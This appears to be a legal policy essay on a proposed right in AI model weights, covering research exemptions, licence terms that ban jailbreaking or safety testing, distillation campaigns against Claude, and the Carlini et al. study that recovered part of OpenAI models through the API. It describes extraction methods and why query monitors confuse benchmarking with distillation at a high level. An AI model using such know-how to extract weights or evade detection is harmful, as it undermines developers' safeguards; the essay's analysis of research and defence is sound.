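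Critics of vetting object that it lets the vetter choose who can criticise a model. An AI company could reject a group that had embarrassed it. A government could be just as selective, especially if it had bought the model or wanted the company's support. Section 1201(e) already exempts some authorised investigative and security work by government employees and contractors. If an AI law did the same and also let the government vet everyone else, officials could hire friendly evaluators and deny the exemption to the rest.

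This objection is strong enough to rule out vetting for public interfaces, where the danger is small and criticism is most useful. It is weaker for secret weights, because the alternative to vetting is probably no outside access. In that case, the law could let the vetting body consider only whether a group can keep the weights secure and whether a competitor controls the group, not its research aims or past publications. A rejected group should get written reasons and a quick appeal to a court, and the owner should have no veto.

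The text-mining exemptions also let a university skip security vetting if it protects the works as well as it protects its own highly confidential information. The same rule could work for a small model taken from a phone app. It would be too lenient for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because many universities have no secrets that dangerous, and a court would examine their security only after the weights had leaked.

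## Whether a licence can cancel the exemption

A researcher can have a statutory right to test a model and still break a contract by testing it. This happens when the owner's licence or terms of service forbid what the exemption allows, a problem usually called contract override. EU copyright directives make some of these terms unenforceable. US courts have often enforced them, though some recent decisions went the other way. Neither approach gives a researcher the right to keep her account with the model's owner.

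### What developers' terms forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing the company's safeguards. They also allow research, benchmarking and model evaluation, but the boundary between evaluation and safety testing is unclear. Someone who counts how often ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice is doing both. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, an older text that still mentions GPT-3, OpenAI welcomes research on safety and bias problems. A careful tester would therefore seek a written exception or keep to an invited programme such as OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*.

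Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking Claude, or training any AI model on its outputs, without Anthropic's prior authorisation. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern the API, forbid such training only for competing models, but they incorporate the usage policy, so API customers must follow the stricter rule. The commercial terms date from June 2025 and were still current in late October 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

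The 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbids customers from building competing models or extracting weights, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* reports similar bans in the 2026 version. Google's separate Prohibited Use Policy, whose published history then listed December 2024 as the last revision, covers attempts to get around safety filters.

Meta's licence for Llama 4, dated April 2025, is much more permissive, although its use policy forbids removing safety measures.

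| | Reverse engineering | Training other models | Benchmarking | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden, unless the law prevents such a ban | Forbidden for substitutes for OpenAI's models | Allowed | Forbidden if "unsolicited" |
| Anthropic | Forbidden | Forbidden for any model without authorisation | No specific ban | Jailbreaking forbidden without authorisation |
| Google | Forbidden, including extraction of weights | Forbidden for competing models | Allowed for preview models, but with limits on sharing outputs | Getting around safety filters forbidden, with room for exceptions |
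| Meta (Llama 4) | No specific ban | Allowed, but a released model's name must begin with "Llama" | No specific ban | Removing safety measures forbidden |

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement with API customers let them train classifiers on its outputs if they did not distribute or sell the classifiers. The agreement calls this a "Permitted Exception", a phrase that the US distillation bills also use but do not define. The shared phrase makes it more likely that the bills mean an exception granted by the owner. A newer agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), and OpenAI's November policies still mention the exception. The Montreal laboratory could not have relied on the exception in the 2025 agreement, because it gives its classifier away. It would have had to argue that the classifier did not compete with OpenAI's products, which include a free moderation tool.

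### European rules that cancel contrary terms

Article 5(3) of the EU Software Directive lets anyone with a right to use a copy of a program observe, study or test how it works, in order to determine the ideas behind it. They may do this while loading, running or storing the program in ways they are entitled to. Article 8 makes any contract term that contradicts this "null and void".

The leading case is SAS Institute v. World Programming. SAS sold statistical software, and customers wrote their own programs in its language. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of a cheap edition meant for learners, ran them to study how they worked, and wrote a competing product that could run the customers' programs. SAS complained that the licence allowed only non-production use. In 2012 the EU Court of Justice held that a licensee may study a program while using it in ways the licence allows,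 and that copyright does not protect a program's functionality. The English courts then rejected SAS's claim that studying the software had broken the licence.

SAS also sued in the United States over the same conduct under the same licence. The courts held that World Programming had broken the licence, and a jury found fraud. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld an award of about $79 million, which included triple damages under North Carolina law. An English court later refused to enforce that judgment, partly because doing so would conflict with the policy of the Software Directive. The shared facts make the English and American cases unusually easy to compare, although the fraud finding accounts for some of the difference in outcome.

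Article 5(3) would help AI researchers less than it helped World Programming. It protects people who have a right to use a copy of a program, and an API customer never receives a copy of ChatGPT. Weights also may not count as a program. Llama 4's weights can be downloaded, but Meta's use policy withholds the licence for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU. A doctoral student in Paris who downloads one may therefore have no right to use it, and so no right under the directive to test it. A drafter should protect anyone who has the weights without having stolen them, with or without a licence from the owner.

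The Database Directive has a similar rule in Article 15. It voids terms that stop a lawful user from making normal use of a database or taking insubstantial parts of it, but it does not mention the research exception in Article 9. If weights count as a database, a licence could still forbid a university from extracting a substantial part of them for research under Article 9.

The 2019 copyright directive partly closes this gap. Its text-mining exemption for research organisations, in Article 3, also covers extracting material from databases, and Article 7 makes contrary contract terms unenforceable. The directive defines mining as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and correlations, which could describe much interpretability work. But the exemption applies only if the researcher has lawful access to the material. Companies that sell evaluations would usually have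 to rely on Article 4, a general mining exception that owners can opt out of and that Article 7 does not protect from contract terms.

These gaps exist because each directive cancels only the contract terms that conflict with listed articles, so a contract can override any exception missing from the list. A law on model weights should protect the whole research exemption, including publication, from contract terms, rather than only some parts of it.

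### Contract claims in US courts

The US copyright statute has no general rule like Article 8. US courts instead ask whether federal copyright law displaces, or preempts, the contract claim. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the statute preempts state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright.

In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), the Federal Circuit enforced a ban on reverse engineering in the licence packaged with Harold Bowers's design software. Baystate had reverse-engineered the software and released a competing product, and the jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract. The court reasoned that people can agree to give up a freedom that copyright law would otherwise leave them. Judge Timothy Dyk dissented on this point, objecting that a publisher could then abolish fair use for all its customers by printing a notice on the box.

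In Davidson v. Jung (2005), the Eighth Circuit enforced a ban on reverse engineering against volunteers who had built a free server for playing Blizzard's games online. The volunteers had clicked to accept terms that included the ban.

The Second Circuit gave contract terms less force in ML Genius v. Google (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics and had caught copies in Google's search results by hiding a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes in the text. It did not own copyright in the lyrics, so it sued Google for breaking its terms, which banned commercial copying. The court held that this was in substance a copyright claim and that copyright law displaced it.

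In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims over the scraping of public posts. X's users own the copyright in their posts. Judge William Alsup concluded that X was trying to set up its own private copyright system, which would have let it forbid copying that federal law permits.

Henderson and Lemley argue that this trend could make AI companies' terms hard to enforce. Weights and outputs are mostly not copyrightable, so it is unclear what the companies are licensing. A court may refuse to enforce a ban on using outputs if it sees the ban as an attempt to recreate copyright by contract. They expect courts to be less likely to enforce bans on building competing models than bans on harmful uses.

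Their argument is strongest for terms against copying outputs or training on them. Even there, a court could reason that copyright law does not concern text that has no author, and so leaves people free to make contracts about it. The argument is weaker for terms that restrict safety testing. A ban on jailbreaking restricts how a customer uses a service, which resembles copyright much less than a ban on copying lyrics does. The terms that most directly affect a red team are therefore among those a court is least likely to strike down.

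The financial risk from a contract claim may be modest. Anthropic's commercial terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for obligations to cover third-party claims. A small laboratory that spent $2,000 on the API in that period would owe Anthropic at most $2,000 in ordinary contract damages, though Anthropic could still seek an injunction. Disputes over damages would generally go to private arbitration, so courts may take years to settle whether the terms are enforceable.

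Fair use did not protect Baystate, and the statutory exemption for interoperability did not protect the volunteers in Davidson. If Congress created a right in weights with a research exemption but said nothing about contracts, owners would cite both cases to argue that a licence can override the exemption. A drafter should include a sentence voiding contract terms that conflict with the exemption, which would remove most of that argument.

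### Why an unprotected database left its users worse off

In Ryanair v. PR Aviation (2015), the EU Court of Justice reached the odd result that an owner with no exclusive right can sometimes impose stricter terms than an owner who has one.

PR Aviation ran a website that compared fares on low-cost airlines and took a commission on bookings. It collected flight data automatically from Ryanair's website, after ticking a box to accept terms that forbade this. The Dutch appeal court found that Ryanair had not shown the investment needed for the database right, and treated PR Aviation's use as normal use, which the law allows. The Dutch Supreme Court then asked the EU court whether the Database Directive's protections for users apply to a database that neither copyright nor the database right covers.

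The EU court held that the directive's user protections, including Article 15, do not apply to a database that falls outside the directive, because the directive gives users those protections in return for the right it gives the owner. Ryanair could therefore restrict the use of its data by contract, subject to national law. PR Aviation pointed out that owners of unprotected databases would then have more contractual freedom than owners of protected ones. The court replied that owners of protected databases get something valuable in exchange, a right that exists without any contract.

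Model weights may be in the same position as Ryanair's flight data. Suppose a company in Dublin publishes its model under a licence that forbids safety testing, and a researcher in Lyon accepts the licence. If neither copyright nor the database right covers the weights, nothing in those directives cancels the ban. If the EU then created a right in weights, with a research exemption that no contract could remove, the company would have stronger protection, but the ban would be void and the researcher could do the testing that the licence now forbids.

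The same change could leave the student who got her copy of the weights from a colleague worse off. She has no contract for the law to void, and the new right would restrict her if the exemption were too narrow for her project. A new right with a strong exemption therefore mostly helps people who are bound by a contract.

Ryanair is also a poor argument for creating the right, because legislators can void contract terms that forbid exempt research without giving owners a new right. If they do create the right, the rule against such terms should apply to every model, whether or not the right covers it. Otherwise a company could avoid the rule by failing to qualify for the right, and once a 10-year right like the one Liao proposes expired, a licence could forbid research that the statute had protected until then.

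### A US law against gag clauses

Congress has already cancelled one kind of contract term without creating any property right. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids small print that punishes customers for bad reviews. It followed cases such as that of KlearGear, an online shop that demanded $3,500 from a couple in Utah over a critical review.

The Act voids terms in a standard-form contract that stop an individual customer from publishing a review, a "performance assessment" or a similar analysis of what she bought, or that penalise her for doing so. It also bans offering a contract that contains such a term, and lets the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general enforce the ban. The ban matters because a void term can still deter customers who don't know it is void, and few would think to check.

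Some AI terms may already conflict with the Act. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". If Anthropic used that clause against a subscriber for publishing a critical assessment of Claude, the subscriber would have a good argument that the clause was void. The April 2026 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbids customers from disclosing a preview model's outputs to anyone else, which makes a benchmark of the model much less useful because others can't check it against the outputs. The terms exempt many models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through Google's enterprise API.

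The Act would not protect most research teams. It covers individuals who are parties to the contract, not universities or companies. It protects what a customer publishes but not the testing behind it, so it would not void a ban on jailbreaking. It also allows terms that protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and an AI company might say these include a hidden system prompt. A model-weight law could use the Act's structure and enforcement but also cover organisations and testing.

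### The freedom-of-contract objection

The natural objection is that adults and companies should be free to make their own contracts. A developer might offer a model at a low price, or offer it at all, only because customers promise not to probe it. If the law cancels that promise, the developer may raise the price or withdraw the model. Owners also have a serious reason for strict terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

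This objection is weak when nobody negotiated the terms. A student who signs up for ChatGPT can't remove the clause on safety testing, and she will find other restrictions if she tries Claude or Gemini. The terms also affect people who never agreed to them. Parents whose children use a chatbot have an interest in someone testing it, but they have no say when a customer agrees not to.

The objection is much stronger when the two sides agreed to a restriction as part of an exchange. METR accepted limits on what it could publish in return for reasoning transcripts that OpenAI's ordinary customers could not see. If METR had been free to ignore those limits, OpenAI would probably not have shared the transcripts. A law that voided every restriction on research would make such arrangements harder to reach.

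The Consumer Review Fairness Act covers only standard terms that customers have no real chance to negotiate. The EU directives void a ban on testing a program even if the parties negotiated it. For AI models the American approach seems better, with one addition. A company could call any agreement "negotiated" by having a researcher sign it separately, so the law should uphold a restriction only if the researcher received access that ordinary customers do not get. Even then, the restriction should cover only confidentiality and the timing of publication, and should not let the company suppress a finding that its model is dangerous.

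Companies might also try to avoid the rule by choosing which law governs the contract. Under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, the law of a European user's home country normally applies, but California law applies to business use. A self-employed tester in Berlin might then have a contract governed by the law of a state with no equivalent of Article 8. The statute should therefore say that its rule on contracts applies to research done within the country, whatever law the contract names.

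### Closed accounts

Suppose a law voids Anthropic's ban on jailbreaking, and a researcher then jailbreaks Claude through the API. She has not broken the contract, so Anthropic can't sue her for breach or suspend her for violating that term. But Anthropic's commercial terms let it end the contract on 30 days' notice without needing a reason. In its consumer terms, Anthropic reserves the right to end a user's access at any time without notice.

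OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) list specific grounds for closing an account, but one is broad, covering any user who could cause "risk or harm" to OpenAI or anyone else. A company could easily say that about a red team. OpenAI's European terms add that it must decide this "reasonably and objectively", so a researcher could argue in her local court that it had not.

Once a company closes a researcher's account, the exemption protects little. She may still be free to publish what she found, but she cannot repeat the test or check whether the company fixed the flaw. To prevent this, a legislature has to restrict the closure itself, for example by forbidding companies to end or limit access because of exempt research. The motive would be hard to prove when the contract lets the company close an account without a reason. The law could presume retaliation if the closure comes within, say, six months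 of a report to the company, and let the company rebut the presumption with evidence of fraud, unpaid bills or a genuine security threat.

Most of this difficulty does not arise with open-weight models. Meta can end a Llama licence if the user breaches it, but ignoring a void term is not a breach. Researchers also keep their own copy of the model, so they can carry on testing without an account that Meta could close.

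## Keeping distillation and weight theft outside the exemption

A company could copy a competitor's model and claim to be doing safety research. A thief could steal someone else's weights from a laboratory with weak security. An exemption needs conditions that address both risks, but several obvious conditions would block honest evaluators and do little to hinder copiers.

### The distillation campaigns

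In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. The companies targeted skills that set Claude apart, such as reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores for training another model. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

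Later campaigns were larger. In June, Anthropic told two senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The largest campaign Anthropic has reported involved more than 151 million exchanges over three months, according to Khilar (2026) in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*.

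In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI concluded in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which shows how much the companies wanted the data but not how much it improved their models. Earlier in the year, Just Security had pointed out that the public evidence came from the targeted companies and didn't settle that question. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its K3 model, but didn't explain how the government knew.

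An exemption for "safety research" could give such companies a defence. MiniMax could publish a paper, perhaps even a good one, on the mistakes Claude makes when writing code, then train its own model on the 13 million answers. That model might lack Claude's safeguards, so the harm could go well beyond Anthropic's lost sales.

Some evidence suggests that distillers already pose as researchers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because people exploited these routes most often to set up fraudulent accounts. But it gave no numbers, and it described no company that defended its distillation as research after being caught. The distillers relied on concealment, so an exemption would matter to them only after they were caught. A good condition on the exemption would then defeat their research defence without disqualifying many honest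 researchers.

### Limits on the number of queries

A cap on queries is the simplest safeguard to write, but it would stop the wrong people. The table gives rounded averages.

| | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 |
| Largest campaign Anthropic has reported | 151 million | 3,500 | 43,000 |
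| One evaluator running 5,000 prompts ten times each | 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 |

A cap of 10,000 exchanges per account would stop the evaluator but not the average account in the first two campaigns. Even a cap of 45,000 would stop her, and it would let through the average account in the largest campaign. A cap on each organisation's total would work better against MiniMax. But a cap low enough to stop DeepSeek would also stop the Montreal laboratory, whose 200,000 answers would exceed DeepSeek's reported total.

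Monitoring query patterns doesn't solve the problem either. Khilar built a monitor that looks for groups of accounts asking unusually coordinated questions, and tested it on real chatbot conversations with simulated distillation campaigns mixed in. Ordinary benchmarking, in which three or ten accounts worked through a standard set of maths questions, set off the monitor in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. In a final test on later data, Khilar's most robust version flagged benchmarking from ten accounts every time and from three accounts 34% of the time. The conversations came from a consumer chatbot, so the rates could differ for API customers, but the problem would remain because both activities involve several accounts suddenly asking about the same subject.

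Small volumes of output can also transfer valuable abilities. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected Gemini's reasoning and answers for 59,000 questions, selected 1,000 examples, and used them to train an open-weight Qwen model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on a 30-problem maths competition rose from 27% to 50%, then to 57% with a technique that controls how long it reasons. OpenAI's o1-preview, a leading reasoning model released the previous year, scored 45%. Any cap high enough to allow useful evaluation would also allow someone to collect 1,000 answers.

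The experiment doesn't show that 1,000 answers are enough to copy Gemini. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples raised the score only to 37%, so the selection probably mattered. The team had queried Gemini about 59,000 times to build the pool it selected from. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen could already reason and that their training only activated the ability. Khilar found that a small model with little mathematical ability kept improving as its training examples rose from 1,000 to 10,000. A company that wants abilities its own model lacks may therefore need far more data than the s1 team used.

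Heavy querying is a good reason to ask a researcher what she is doing, but it shouldn't decide whether the exemption covers her.

### Technical defences

AI companies can prevent much distillation themselves. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic did this by restricting access to Claude's reasoning, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). An exemption can leave companies free to restrict this access, although doing so can make safety research harder. For example, METR relied on the agents' raw reasoning when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

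NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, to make the collected data less useful. This is much more dangerous for research, because benchmarking can look so much like distillation that a company could wrongly suspect an evaluator and give her altered answers. She might then publish false results about the model without finding out.

A low overall error rate would not remove this risk. Anthropic's classifiers produce fewer than 0.1% false positives, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but the mistakes could fall mainly on evaluators, who behave least like ordinary customers. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic can block legitimate requests and still charge for them. A researcher whose request is blocked at least knows that she didn't get an answer. The law should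 require companies to refuse suspicious requests openly, or to tell a researcher who identifies herself whether they altered her answers.

### Fraud, purpose and use

Excluding account fraud from the exemption would defeat the research defence in the February cases and the Alibaba case, without anyone having to establish why the companies wanted the answers. A drafter could borrow the test Maldonado proposed for the House bill, which combines account fraud with systematic extraction and would harm few honest researchers. The rule should, however, distinguish someone like Reid Southen, who opened new accounts after Midjourney banned him, from a company that runs thousands of false identities.

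Honest researchers could easily meet a requirement that the work have a research purpose, but a distiller who prepared could also satisfy it on paper. Muennighoff and colleagues were plainly doing research, and they also produced a competitive reasoning model. MiniMax's rapid switch to the new Claude suggests it wanted to copy the latest version, but a safety evaluator would also want to test a new model as soon as it came out. The US bills' method of inferring purpose from query patterns has the same weakness.

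A company's use of a model's answers is usually easier to establish than its reason for collecting them. The exemption could therefore forbid anyone to deploy or sell a model trained under it. MiniMax could then study Claude's answers but not build a product from them. The ban would have to cover later models trained on the same answers or on the first model's outputs. Otherwise, MiniMax could train a "research" model, keep it unreleased, and distil it into the product it sells.

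The ban should cover only models that could substitute for the original. If it covered every trained model, the Montreal laboratory couldn't release its classifier, even though OpenAI's customers would not use the classifier instead of ChatGPT.

A narrower ban would still restrict work like s1. The s1 team publicly released the model's weights, training examples and code. Under this ban, the exemption would cover the experiment and the published scores, but the team would need Google's permission to release the model and the full set of Gemini's reasoning. Without that permission, other researchers would find the work harder to check and build on. Letting the team share both with researchers who accept the same ban would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

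That drawback seems acceptable, because otherwise a company could get a friendly university to publish the training data it wanted. The same reasoning applies to a model's answers. A paper can quote a few hundred so that readers can check its findings, but publishing 13 million would amount to releasing a training set.

### Deleting and storing answers

Requiring researchers to delete a model's answers after a study would do little to stop a distiller. Once MiniMax had trained on Claude's answers, it could delete them all and still keep the benefit in its own weights.

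The deletion rule would hurt honest researchers more. A team that had deleted its data could not defend its scoring against a critic, and if the company had retired the model, nobody could collect the answers again. A better rule would let researchers keep the answers in restricted storage, with a log of who copied them. Deletion makes more sense for secret weights recovered in a test and for other people's personal data.

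### Security for copied weights

Sharing a model with researchers can make it available to anyone, as the early leak of Llama's weights showed. Each laboratory that holds a copy is another target for thieves, and one careless staff member can undo everyone else's precautions.

Research on published weights doesn't add to this risk, unless the researcher makes a dangerous modified version. A security duty matters when the researcher holds something that the public can't get, and it should depend on what that is:

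- For weights taken from a phone app, encrypted storage and a short list of people with access should be enough. The owner has already put the file on its customers' phones.
- For the secret weights of a powerful model, researchers should normally work on the owner's premises or at a secure institution and take no copy away. If a copy is unavoidable, it should stay on computers with no internet connection, and someone independent should inspect the arrangements before the weights arrive.
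- For a closed model that has leaked, the law could let a researcher study the copy she found if she secures it and gives it to nobody else. She didn't steal it, and criminals may be using it too. But if the exemption also let her share it, any website could distribute stolen weights and call itself a research archive.

A single standard strict enough for the most powerful models would confine all of this work to rich institutions.

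A laboratory that followed the rules and still suffered a theft should keep its exemption, as long as it tells the owner immediately. If it lost the exemption automatically, it would have a reason to hide the theft.

### A study that recovered commercial weights

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* by Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) is the hardest case for these conditions. Many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, though one worked at OpenAI and others at universities. With ordinary API access and less than $20, they recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, almost exactly, apart from a mathematical ambiguity they could not resolve. They also worked out the width of GPT-3.5, a clue to its total size, and estimated that recovering the whole last layer of one version would cost under $2,000. They didn't do it, to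 protect the weights.

OpenAI approved the extraction beforehand and later confirmed the results. Carlini and colleagues deleted the data, told every company they knew to be vulnerable, and withheld the width of GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's request. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the technique or make it more expensive, and the team published only after the affected companies had defences. The team saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer and no obvious way to extend the technique to the rest of a model.

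The study looks like theft on paper, since a rival's employees recovered secret weights, but it would have met the conditions on fraud and use, because OpenAI knew about the work and the team didn't build a competing model. A query cap would have stopped it, because recovering babbage's layer took up to 40 million queries, even though they cost only $12. An exemption that excluded all recovery of weights would not have covered it either.

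It is less clear what should happen when the owner refuses. Carlini and colleagues chose their five models because these were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. If OpenAI had also refused, the leak might have stayed open until somebody less careful used it. Another group found the same vulnerability at about the same time, so this was a real possibility.

The exemption should therefore cover such tests without the owner's permission, but on stricter terms than ordinary querying. The researcher should recover no more than she needs to prove the leak, as the team did with GPT-3.5. She should report it to the owner before publishing, keep the recovered weights secret, and delete them once the owner confirms the problem or a fixed period passes. As with other tests, she shouldn't have to give notice beforehand.

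### The burden of proof

A company can see which questions a researcher asked, but not what she did with the answers, so the law can reasonably require her to produce records such as her research plan, the accounts she used, a list of the models she trained and her storage log. Once she has produced them, the company or the government should have to prove that she broke a condition of the exemption. If the burden were hers, she would have to prove that she had never secretly passed 50,000 answers to anyone, which is close to impossible.

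*The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, describes another bill, which would give AI companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate against threats such as distillation. The companies would have to prove that they qualified and notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and the bill would not protect bad-faith conduct. Large companies with legal departments could meet these terms much more easily than a doctoral student could.

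The bill could also affect researchers directly. If companies share lists of suspected distillers, an evaluator whom one company lists by mistake could lose her accounts at several others. A company that shares a researcher's name should have to tell the others when it clears her.

Rules on the burden of proof help only people who get a hearing. Unless Congress adds a hearing to the distillation bills, a foreign laboratory could keep perfect records and still appear on the public list of attackers before anyone had reviewed those records.

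### Choosing among the safeguards

| Condition | Effect on abuse | Cost to honest research |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries | Small, because distillers use many accounts | High |
| Research purpose | Small on its own | Low |
| No account fraud | Large against the February and Alibaba campaigns | Low, if the rule allows for researchers who return after a ban |
| No deployment or sale of a substitute model | Large, if someone can trace the training data | Moderate, mainly for work like s1 |
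| Deletion of all answers | Small | High |
| Security for non-public weights | Large against theft, none against distillation | Low for app models, high for powerful ones |
| Notice to the owner before testing | Moderate, because the owner can watch the account | High |
| Report to the owner before publishing a leak | Moderate, because the owner can fix the leak | Low |
| Records of accounts, training and storage | Moderate, because they make the other rules easier to enforce | Low to moderate |

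The fraud exclusion and the ban on substitute models would prevent the most distillation while hindering research the least, particularly if researchers also had to keep records. Preventing weight theft requires the separate security duty.

These rules would still be hard to enforce against a friendly university that secretly passes Claude's answers to a Chinese AI company. But such a company can already buy access through commercial proxy services. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, far more than it would need to collect as many answers as any university laboratory could.

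## Interoperability between AI models

Most interoperability between AI models involves no copying of weights, so it would stay lawful under an exclusive right in weights without any exemption. The main cases that do involve copying are adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a particular model behaves, and monitoring tools that read a model's activations. Building either usually requires running the model's weights. Liao's exception is limited to research, evaluation and safety assessment, so it would not cover a company that ran the weights only to sell a compatible product.

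### Four kinds of interoperability

A recital in the Software Directive defines interoperability as "the ability to exchange information and mutually to use the information" exchanged (EU Monitor, *Directive 2009/24*, 2009). People apply the word to AI models in at least four ways.

A company that wrote its customer-service software for OpenAI's API can often switch to another model by changing a web address, an account key and the model's name. DeepSeek's API accepts requests in OpenAI's format, and so does vLLM, free software for running open-weight models such as Llama. Their developers did not need OpenAI's weights to copy this format.

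Models can also share file formats and tokenisers. Many programs can open weights stored as safetensors, a format from Hugging Face. Writing a program that reads safetensors files copies no weights, but converting Llama's file to another format copies all of them, so doing that without a licence would infringe. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Its vocabulary is a list of text fragments and is not part of the weights. A loosely drafted statute might still cover the vocabulary, since the Beijing court in the Douyin case counted even the size of a convolution kernel as a parameter.

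Adapters are harder to move between models. A hospital might train an adapter on Llama so that the model writes discharge letters in the hospital's style, then want to use the adapter with a newer model. Training the adapter means running Llama, and moving it usually means running both models. Both steps would infringe without a licence or an exemption.

Protocols connect models to other software. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a standard way to use tools such as a calendar or a database. The calendar's developer never handles the model's weights, so a right in weights would not affect her.

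### Copying software to make it compatible

In the early 1990s, Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered a licence, but Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Accolade instead bought a console and three game cartridges, translated the games' programs into readable code, and compared them to find what they had in common. Its engineers described the console's requirements in a manual, which Accolade used to make its own games compatible. The only Sega code in those games was a file of about 20 to 25 bytes, in games of at least 500,000 bytes each.

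Sega sued, and a trial judge ordered Accolade to stop. The Ninth Circuit reversed the copyright ruling in *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc* (1992). Judge Reinhardt's opinion treats disassembling a program as fair use if it is the only way to reach the parts that copyright does not protect and the copier has a legitimate reason to reach them. Accolade's wish to compete with Sega's games did not rule out fair use.

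The same court went further in Sony v. Connectix (2000). Connectix had copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The court ruled that the copying was fair use, even though Connectix was replacing the console rather than making games for it. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. A later Copyright Office report, which Project DISCO quotes, concluded that courts generally treat this kind of temporary copying as fair use.

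In Google v. Oracle (2021), the copied code stayed in the finished product. Google had copied roughly 11,500 lines of Java code used to call ready-made functions, so that programmers could write Android apps with commands they already knew. The Supreme Court found fair use by six votes to two, but it only assumed that copyright covered the lines, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Google v. Oracle*. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling mentions the harm to the public if Oracle had too much power over new applications. A company that copies the field names in OpenAI's API would be copying far less and could make the same argument.

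European law has a narrower statutory rule. Article 6 of the Software Directive (*Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2009) allows decompilation (turning a program back into readable code) only when it is "indispensable" for making an independently created program interoperable with others. The person decompiling must have a right to use a copy of the program, or be acting for someone who does. The information needed for interoperability must not already be readily available, and she may decompile only the parts she needs. She can't use what she learns for any other goal, or to make a program substantially similar in its expression.

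Section 1201(f) of the US copyright statute sets similar conditions for bypassing a technical lock. According to a USENIX conference slide, the sole purpose must be to identify information needed for two programs to work together, and that information must not be readily available elsewhere. The legal scholar Aaron Perzanowski argues that narrow wording and judicial misinterpretation have left the statute's safeguards for interoperability largely ineffective. The volunteers who built a free server for Blizzard's games relied on section 1201(f) in court and lost.

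None of these rules would automatically limit a new right in weights, because they all belong to copyright law. In the Sega case, Sega argued that Congress must have meant to forbid copying programs for analysis, because section 906 expressly allowed it only for chips. The court disagreed, partly because Congress had created the chip right separately from copyright. By similar reasoning, an owner could argue that fair use doesn't limit a separate right in weights unless Congress says so.

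### Information that only the weights can supply

A test like Article 6's would ask what a developer needs to know and whether she can find it out without copying the weights.

| Goal | Information needed | Available without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests to Claude instead of ChatGPT | The format of requests and answers | Yes, Anthropic publishes it for customers |
| Open Llama's weights file in another program | The file format and tokeniser | Yes, from public documentation and files |
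| Let a model use a calendar | The protocol | Yes, it is public |
| Train an adapter for Llama | How Llama's layers respond to text | Generally not |
| Build a monitor that reads Llama's activations | What those activations look like | Generally not |

Adapters are the strongest candidate for an exemption because of how they work. LoRA, a common method, leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It pairs each weight matrix W that it adapts with two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. Matrix A multiplies the activations that reach that layer, and B turns the result into a correction to the layer's output.

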